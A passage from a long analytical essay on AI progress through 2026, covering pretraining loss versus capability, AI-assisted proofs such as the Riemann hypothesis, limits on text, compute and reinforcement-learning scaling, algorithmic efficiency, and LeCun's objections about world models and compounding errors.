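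| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair for testing the premise, because neither received the heavy reinforcement learning on reasoning that produced o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher, which fits the premise. But o1 beat GPT-4o by 15.5 points at about the same loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, yet scored 130, 133 and 140. So better prediction did increase ability, but for a time reinforcement learning increased it more.

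The timing of the bends in the curves fits this. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress on three of four measures of ability had sped up by April because of reasoning models. In a November post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI's score therefore began rising faster while its loss was nearly flat, the reverse of what happened in early 2026.

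METR's research note of December 5 starts from the expectation that loss and the capability indices should have bent together. Techkoll reports that the note's three authors think loss probably tracks at least some aspects of intelligence. The note explains the mismatch by differences in how well models use long outputs. Both capability indices let models use long outputs flexibly, and the note suggests that the balance between this skill and a low loss has varied among OpenAI's models over the years. METR labels such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. The explanation could be tested with a benchmark that limits every model to a very short answer. If it is right, the results should show a bend in early 2026, about when the loss does.

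### The argument for a ceiling at the human level

A common argument holds that a language model can't surpass the people who wrote its training text, and nothing so far shows that it can. Pretraining rewards a network for assigning high probability to what people wrote, including their mistakes. Where most writers get something wrong, the network lowers its loss by getting it wrong too. A perfect imitator of human writing would therefore write only as well as people do.

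The description of pretraining is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow, partly because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky pointed this out in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023). A chemist can report the yield of a reaction by reading it off an instrument, but a network without that reading would have to understand the reaction better than the chemist does to predict the yield well. The ability needed to predict text well is therefore not limited to the ability of the people who wrote it, though this doesn't show that any network has reached that level.

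A model can also surpass the individual writers it learns from by combining what they know. No mathematician has read everything in mathematics, but an LLM has come close. Individual writers' errors can also cancel out. Edwin Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with chess in "Transcendence" (2024). They trained a network only on games between players rated 1,000 or below, which is beginner level, and it played at around 1,500. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the right move and the others split evenly among six blunders. A network that imitates them faithfully plays the right move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the move it considers likeliest gets it right every time.

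The effect has limits. When Zhang's team trained a network on players rated up to 1,500, it did not clearly surpass them, apparently because their mistakes were less varied, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the voters share. A rating of 1,500 is also only that of an ordinary club player, so such pooling hardly explains how a machine could beat a grandmaster.

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for its results rather than for matching what people do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A language model can train in a similar way whenever a program can check its answers, because the program can reward correct answers whether or not a person would have written them.

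"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?", a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, raises a serious objection to this reply. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved as many or more when given up to hundreds of attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made good answers more frequent, without adding any that the base model couldn't reach. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it.

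For long problems, however, the distinction loses its practical meaning. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, it would need about 10³⁰¹ attempts to produce the whole proof. Training that raises accuracy on each step to 99.9% reduces this to about three attempts. The base model "contained" the proof only in the sense that it could have produced it by chance, as random typing could. Such training also seems to keep improving models for a long time. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to give "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Log-linear means that each equal gain takes a multiple of the effort needed for the last, so these returns diminish as well.

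### Mathematics from May to December 2026

If training on human text limited what models could do, the limit should have shown in mathematics, where the best people have left a public list of problems they couldn't solve. On May 20, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem about points in the plane. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts this as the first time an LLM settled a problem of any fame. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September.

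On October 6 the company released hundreds of results. Williams counts 706, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives 377 and adds that almost all came from a simple prompt. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving NP-hard problems, which are notoriously difficult. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's October post "The Mathocalypse" quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

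The Riemann hypothesis was proved on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

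Two more results followed within two weeks. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Andreas Maier's article "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" gives the background. On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported it in "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere".

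These results show that the ceiling doesn't exist, at least in mathematics. The matrix result is especially hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs repeat the consensus of their training text. Many researchers expected the exponent to be 2, so a system that wrote what experts would have written should have tried to prove that incorrect value.

The machine's share of the credit varies from case to case. Alpöge's expertise played a major part in the Riemann proof, over repeated attempts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, in which he steered the work toward a setting where two ideas might combine, and Claude then far outpaced him. He expects one suggestion, about how many times to repeat a certain construction, to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The October results are better evidence of what a model can do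 with little help. Pooling evidently mattered too, since the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann argument "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

Hardly anyone expected the solution so soon. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. People who studied the problem were no better at predicting when this ability would arrive than people using a loss curve.

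### Choosing experiments

Research involves deciding what to try next as well as proving theorems, and researchers often call skill at these decisions "taste". In October, Jaffe and Sherburn published "TasteVal", which tests this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always carries them out, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, which is a demanding comparison because a different expert could be the best on each task. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

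Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development looks at real work instead. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, so the increase is more trustworthy than either percentage, provided that the ratings didn't become more biased in the models' favor between February and August.

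METR examined Anthropic more closely. It found that progress at the company had sped up about twofold and guessed that AI was mostly responsible, according to Davidson's summary in *Updates from METR report* (2026). nostalgebraist doubts that explanation, because OpenAI had a similar speedup in 2024, when no AI agent was good enough to have caused it. Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later. The twofold figure is consistent with either explanation. TasteVal doesn't depend on which is right, because it compares a model directly with people.

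### From theorems to general intelligence

Whether this amounts to general intelligence depends on how far the methods carry over to work that no program can grade. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the Riemann proof, expects them to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. That forecast is alarming, but it covers only work that can be tested. Williams considers the possibility that such intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

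Claude produced a Riemann proof that passed a computer's checks, but in the same weeks it failed to explain the same mathematics to human readers. Alpöge tried to get it to write the argument out for them, and the attempts came to more than 250,000 pages. He released none of them, to avoid posting what he called "some massive unreadable travesty". A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but it can't yet certify that a mathematician will understand it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks establish the theorem without explaining it, and reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

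AI's performance on paid work is similarly uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on a test of professional tasks in the same month that OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, though probably with a later model. AI doesn't always succeed even when answers are easy to check. Quanta Magazine reported in November that a race to find elliptic curves of high rank, which are equations with many independent solutions in fractions, had exposed AI's current limits. A computer can confirm these solutions once somebody has found them.

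The range of work that people can test can grow, however. Experiment design looked like a matter of judgment until Jaffe and Sherburn found a way to score it. People can eventually measure the results of much other work, such as whether a patient recovers or a product sells. But these results arrive slowly and only once per attempt, whereas a model can try a proof a million times overnight. So the 2026 results support a prediction of superhuman performance in any field where checking is quick and takes few resources. A sceptic can reasonably ask for separate evidence about fields where checking is slow, and the literature so far offers much less of it.

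Ben Goertzel raised a different doubt. He told Musser in September that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first claim was fair about his own work, but the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture showed that it wasn't true in general, since nobody had been able to prove the conjecture at any speed. Moshkovitz's description of the proof is also hard to reconcile with a lack of creativity in finding arguments. Goertzel may have meant creativity in choosing questions. The theorems don't test that, because people posed the Unique Games Conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and the other well-known problems that models helped to settle in 2026. If a model thought of a question unprompted and mathematicians then found it worth years of their own time, that would be evidence against this version of his view.

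## How far compute and data can grow, and how much progress comes from new methods

Even if lower loss keeps bringing new abilities, developers can keep lowering it by building bigger models only while they can get more text, chips, electricity and money, all of which are limited. How much these limits matter depends on how much of the recent progress came from bigger models.

### The supply of text

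In "Will we run out of data?", Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of how much human writing is available for training. In the 2022 version, they expected developers to exhaust high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. By 2024 they had evidence that carefully filtered web pages work about as well, and that developers can train on the same text more than once. They then estimated the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

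The first forecast failed, in the sense that OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 than at any earlier time on record. The second is still unresolved. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, about an eighth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. If the largest training sets grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from there, they would reach that estimate in the second half of 2027.

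Whether a developer runs short of text depends on the size of the training run. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 18 trillion tokens, which developers can obtain. The text required grows with the square root of compute, so a run a thousand times larger would need almost 600 trillion. Some models are now "overtrained" a hundredfold, meaning that they are trained on 100 times as many tokens per parameter, and they need ten times as much text for the same compute.

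Developers can get more out of the stock of text by training on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (2023) that up to four passes over the same text lower the loss almost as much as new text would. Further passes help less and less. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition, so multiplying it by four would count some of the gain twice.

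Models can also write training text themselves. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learns mainly from the output of the one before, the rarer features of the original text disappear and the output degenerates. That is an unusual way to train a model. When Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the human text and added synthetic text to it, their models did not collapse. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, found that a model trained once on each of ten model-written rephrasings of the same material answered 28.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original.

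Rephrasing existing text gets more out of the facts in it but adds no new ones. Generated problems with checked answers do add information, because the check shows which solutions are right, and the model did not have that information. This works well for mathematics and code, so the shortage of text should matter most in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

### Chips, power and money

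In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that the compute used in training runs, then growing about fourfold a year, could probably keep growing at that rate until 2030. That would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4. Electricity was the tightest physical limit, and chip production would have allowed several times more compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters, a run of that size would need about 800 trillion tokens, so ordinary text would probably run out before electricity became the limit.

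Money also limits growth, and how much is available depends on what investors expect. Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost by about 80. Economies grow by only a few percent a year, so spending can't keep up this pace for long even if investors stay enthusiastic.

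Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Both the time horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, spending on compute also pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months and compute then grew half as fast, the doubling time would become fourteen months. The model assumes that better software cannot sustain rapid progress by itself, though some people at the laboratories expect it to.

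Companies may also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seemed to offer a way around the shortage of text, because a model can attempt problems as often as its developer can afford. But in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that reinforcement learning would soon become unaffordable.

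He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on a mathematics competition against the logarithm of compute, over about a hundredfold range. When the model used 100 times as much compute to think about each problem, its score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so the same gain requires about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take about 10,000 times as much training compute, though the exact figure from these rough chart readings is about 4,300. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in training compute.

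Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggest that a model would need roughly 1,000 times more thinking, or three tenfold increases, to match one of these steps. Reinforcement learning again needs twice as many tenfold increases, so the same improvement would take six, or 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

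The early increases had been cheap because they started from almost nothing. In the table, pretraining costs 1 unit.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

xAI had suggested that Grok 4 was already at the third row. A further millionfold increase from there, Ord calculated, would require a million data centers the size of xAI's and five years of the world's electricity.

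Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because it provides little information per hour of training. In pretraining, every token provides information about how the network's prediction should change, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may work on a proof for an hour and learn only whether it succeeded. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), also by Ord, estimates that a model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training this way than in pretraining.

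### How the argument has held up

The calculation is very sensitive to the slope. If a better method doubled the slope, the number of tenfold steps would halve, and the increase in compute needed for a GPT-sized improvement would drop from 1,000,000 times to 1,000 times. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, cites a study in which one training method had more than twice the slope of another, though the study used far less compute than OpenAI did. The reply adds that OpenAI had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the total cost.

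Ord also extrapolated very far, by a factor of a million. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests two formulas for the returns, a straight line against the logarithm of compute and an S-shaped curve that levels off. Both fit the data closely, but their predictions were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and were less reliable in coding and planning. If the S-shaped curve is right, the returns will be even smaller than Ord estimated.

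A more basic problem is that Ord treated pretraining and reinforcement learning as independent. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss perform better, and that this relationship becomes more regular as the amount increases. Better pretraining therefore makes later training more effective. Ord wrote when he thought pretraining had stalled, about four months before OpenAI's loss began its steep fall.

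Training after pretraining also continued to improve models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Fable 5.1, released in August, had almost the same pretraining loss on Anthropic's data, 0.250 and 0.248. Yet 机器之心 reports that they scored 169.9 and 174.6 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic hasn't published how much reinforcement learning it used to get that gain, or how much of the gain came from better training tasks. So Ord may still be right that repeating the 2025 recipe on a vastly larger scale would be a waste of money, but his forecast that little else was left to scale has held up poorly.

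Ord thought the remaining option was to let models think for longer, which multiplies the cost of every answer. But that cost falls over time. Epoch AI compared two models that each solved about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini needed 43 million tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million and cost about a third as much. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes how some models now also benefit from thinking for longer on a task than they ever did in training. Ord has a fair point that longer thinking gives a model more time without making it more intelligent, but the difference may not matter to someone who wants a theorem proved.

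### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less compute through better methods, such as new network designs, cleaner data and better training procedures. If a developer needed 10²⁵ operations to reach some score last year and needs 2 × 10²⁴ this year, its methods have become five times as efficient. It can match last year's score with less compute or use the original 10²⁵ operations to train a better model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "software progress" in the same way.

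Researchers measure progress from new methods by collecting models with known scores and estimated training compute, then calculating how quickly the compute needed for a fixed score has fallen. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Benchmarks go out of date too quickly to follow one score for long, so in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues combined many of them into a single scale for comparing old and new models. Using this scale, they estimated that the compute needed fell about sixfold a year.

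*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the annual gain in efficiency at 16 to 60 times. It tracks the model that needed the least compute to match each level of capability after another model had reached it first. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. That would make it easy for later models to match them with less. The choice of estimation method matters a great deal, because over three years a threefold annual gain multiplies efficiency by 27, a sixfold gain by 216 and a sixtyfold gain by 216,000.

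Prices offer a check that doesn't require guessing a company's training compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. By their comparison, the cost fell six times as fast as the price of computing, so cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the drop.

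The 13-fold figure is for the cost of running a model, however, so it can't simply replace the sixfold one. Prices also fall when competitors arrive or investors subsidize customers. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that the rate slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. It is also easier to make an existing ability cheaper than to create a new one.

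### Dividing the credit between scale and ideas

The published loss curves have no compute axis, but Kaplan's December post gives some information about compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run.

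Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ would have used five times as many. If methods improved sixfold a year for three years, they contributed a factor of 216, or about three-quarters of the total improvement when both factors are measured in logarithms. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses a similar share, around 60% or 80%.

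Outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, and so underestimated how efficient those models were. Correcting this error doesn't necessarily change the estimated annual rate of progress. If the compute estimates were three times too high every year, the rate would be the same. The error would have hidden an acceleration only if it had grown over time.

A deeper problem with dividing progress neatly into shares is that many ideas work only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Using only part of a network for each token might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher limited to the smaller run would discard the idea. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly every LLM,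 is a real example. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows as networks get larger, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That advantage depends on the design and the compute together, so it makes little sense to credit it to either one alone.

Finding new methods also takes compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The total for one training run excludes the failed experiments that came before it, so a company could keep its final runs small and still depend on owning many chips.

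### Whether ideas vindicate the critics

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 conversation with Patel, Ilya Sutskever argued that companies would have to look for better ways to use the compute they had. They had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, he said, but text is finite, and even a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything. He didn't say that bigger models had stopped improving. He was reluctant to call the growth of reinforcement learning "scaling" at all.

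This has held up well as a description of where progress would come from, and Kaplan's figures closely match it. But it also suggested that pretraining could bring little further improvement, shortly before the loss fell quickly.

But most of the ideas behind recent progress make training more efficient rather than supply the missing ingredient that critics have in mind. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, better methods achieve in about two and a half years what a hundredfold increase in compute would have achieved with the old ones. Developers therefore get the results of further scaling sooner. If present networks lacked something essential, these savings could not supply it, and some ability would stay out of reach however much effective compute developers had.

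Hassabis gives even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. If they are, progress could be rapid for years and still not reach AGI. OpenAI seems to be allowing for that possibility too. The publication Transformer reports that the company has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer architecture, to study new architectures.

The speed-ups of 2024 and 2025 show how much one refinement can accelerate progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The current pace also supports nostalgebraist's reading that the speed-ups came from reasoning training reaching OpenAI first and Anthropic later. If AI agents had set off a second, separate acceleration, we would expect the frontier to be moving at four times its original pace by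 now, and it isn't.

That reading is persuasive about the timing, but other explanations are possible. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggests that Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute, because Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and so might be about five times larger. If so, some of the progress would be due to scale, and Anthropic would have brought forward gains that it couldn't repeat at the same rate.

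### What each version of the scaling claim predicted

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss barely changed, and o3 surpassed GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. *Pretraining alone* doesn't explain this progress, because it implies that ability should follow loss. Its defenders can reply that nobody tested it properly in those years, and the improvement that came with lower loss in 2026 gives their view some support.

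*Scale plus refinement* correctly predicted continued progress from more compute and better versions of existing methods. Reasoning models fit the prediction because they kept the existing training sequence. The success is less impressive because the prediction was hard to get wrong. It didn't specify how fast progress would be or how much would come from refinement, and only a long stall despite growing budgets would have clearly counted against it.

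Supporters of *new principle* disagreed about what would go wrong, so their predictions have to be judged separately. Those who said in 2023 that next-token prediction wouldn't be enough were partly right, since reinforcement learning turned out to matter so much. Yuan Cao's worry that LLMs would never invent anything truly new was much less accurate, because the proofs of 2026 came from systems trained with the existing sequence of steps. LeCun's prediction was about human-level intelligence as a whole, so successes in mathematics and code can't settle it. To support it, he needs to show an ability that barely improves while compute and methods improve a thousandfold.

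## The objection that predicting text cannot produce a model of the world

LeCun suggests that understanding the physical world is such an ability. He grants that language models write code and win mathematics competitions, but no robot can yet clear a table and load a dishwasher as a ten-year-old can, or judge a jump as well as a house cat. He thinks this is because AI systems lack a good world model, an internal representation of how things work that lets a system predict the results of an action. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to test actions before taking them. The term has since become vague. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that "world model" now stands for whatever current AI does badly.

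LeCun argues that text contains too little data, that errors multiply as a model writes, and that predicting the next token doesn't suit signals such as video. Any one of these arguments could be wrong without weakening the other two.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

In a keynote to computer-vision researchers in September 2026, which 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* transcribes, LeCun put all the public text on the internet at about 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take one person some 400,000 years to read. A child's two optic nerves have about two million fibers, each carrying roughly one byte a second. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and has therefore taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. (The transcript has 60,000 hours, which must be a slip, since four years contain only 35,000.)

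An earlier version of the comparison, reproduced in Le's *Model Distillation* (2025), assumed that each fiber carried ten bytes a second and that the text came to 10 trillion tokens. LeCun concluded from it that the child had seen 50 times more data than the largest language models. Under the new assumptions, the child has seen about a fifth more. The lower rate is more defensible because Koch and colleagues estimated in "How Much the Eye Tells the Brain" (2006) that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, which is close to one byte per fiber.

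So the totals are reasonable, but a count of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn. An hour of television static contains a vast number of bytes but teaches a viewer nothing. An hour of looking at a bedroom wall teaches almost nothing either, because each moment repeats the one before. LeCun replies that a system that learns by prediction needs redundancy, since it can only predict one part of a signal from another if the parts are related. This is a good reason to train on video, but it also implies that the structure of the data matters more than the volume.

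Two comparisons make the volume argument look even weaker. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that any such argument should account for blind and deafblind people. Someone blind from birth receives almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes but can still become a lawyer or a physicist. The second comparison is with V-JEPA 2, a video model of the kind LeCun favors, which his former laboratory at Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to *World Models* (2026). That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet V-JEPA 2 understands far less about the world than the child does.

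The objection still holds in a narrower form, about what text leaves out. People seldom write down what everybody can see, such as how a wet glass slips in the hand, so a model trained only on text may never learn it. But leading models now train on images and sound as well. LeCun objects to those models because developers cut the images into tokens and mix them with text, but that is an objection to the method of prediction rather than to what the training data leaves out.

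### Errors that multiply

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun supposes that every token has some chance *e* of making the answer wrong. If the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slides from September 2025, in which he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

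With *e* = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is correct 0.004% of the time, or about once in 23,000 answers. Better training can reduce *e* to 0.001, which raises the rate for 1,000-token answers to 37%, but 10,000-token answers are still almost never correct.

The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists what it takes for granted: that the error rate is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

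The error rate is clearly not the same for every token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) collects studies suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. The rest are things like the second half of a common phrase. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry none, the whole answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carries that risk. This only slows the decay in accuracy unless the risky tokens become rarer as a text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues think they do, but haven't measured it.

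The assumption that errors are independent fails too. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three reasoning models some 200,000 problems of adjustable length, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. They report that LeCun's formula "does not fit the empirical data well". They instead model a mistake as the result of many small, related inaccuracies that eventually cross a threshold. Under their formula, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls as a power of the length, which is slower than exponential decay. The formula fitted most of the tasks closely but failed completely on one.

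One error can also make later errors more likely, which gives LeCun's argument some support. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked them to keep a running total as they received new words. The task needs no planning and hardly any knowledge. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later turns, and increasing model size did not reduce the effect. The effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add up the numbers for 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could do so for 432.

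By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. Sinha and colleagues use the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion from his. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks small on a short test can therefore let a model finish tasks ten times as long.

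The assumption that errors are permanent does the most damage to the argument. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a model and kept sampling until one answer led the others by *k* votes. If each sample is right with probability *p* and there is one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

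pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, so the whole puzzle comes out right about 99% of the time. The system did complete it without a mistake, but the researchers had already divided the puzzle into steps and supplied the strategy.

An outside checker can do the same job when nobody knows the steps in advance. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines of Lean. Even at ten tokens a line, a model writing it in one pass without corrections would need an error rate below one in 240 million tokens to have a 50% chance of success. Claude did not need to be nearly that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again.

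Mistakes in some kinds of work are harder to repair. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) finds that checking helps most where a mistake shows up close to where it happened, as in code and database queries, and does nothing for creative writing. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) also reports that models reliably fix an error when told that somebody else made it, yet miss the identical error in their own output. LeCun's argument therefore identifies a real weakness in long work that can't be checked, but it does not prove that such systems are doomed.

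### Why video is harder to predict than words

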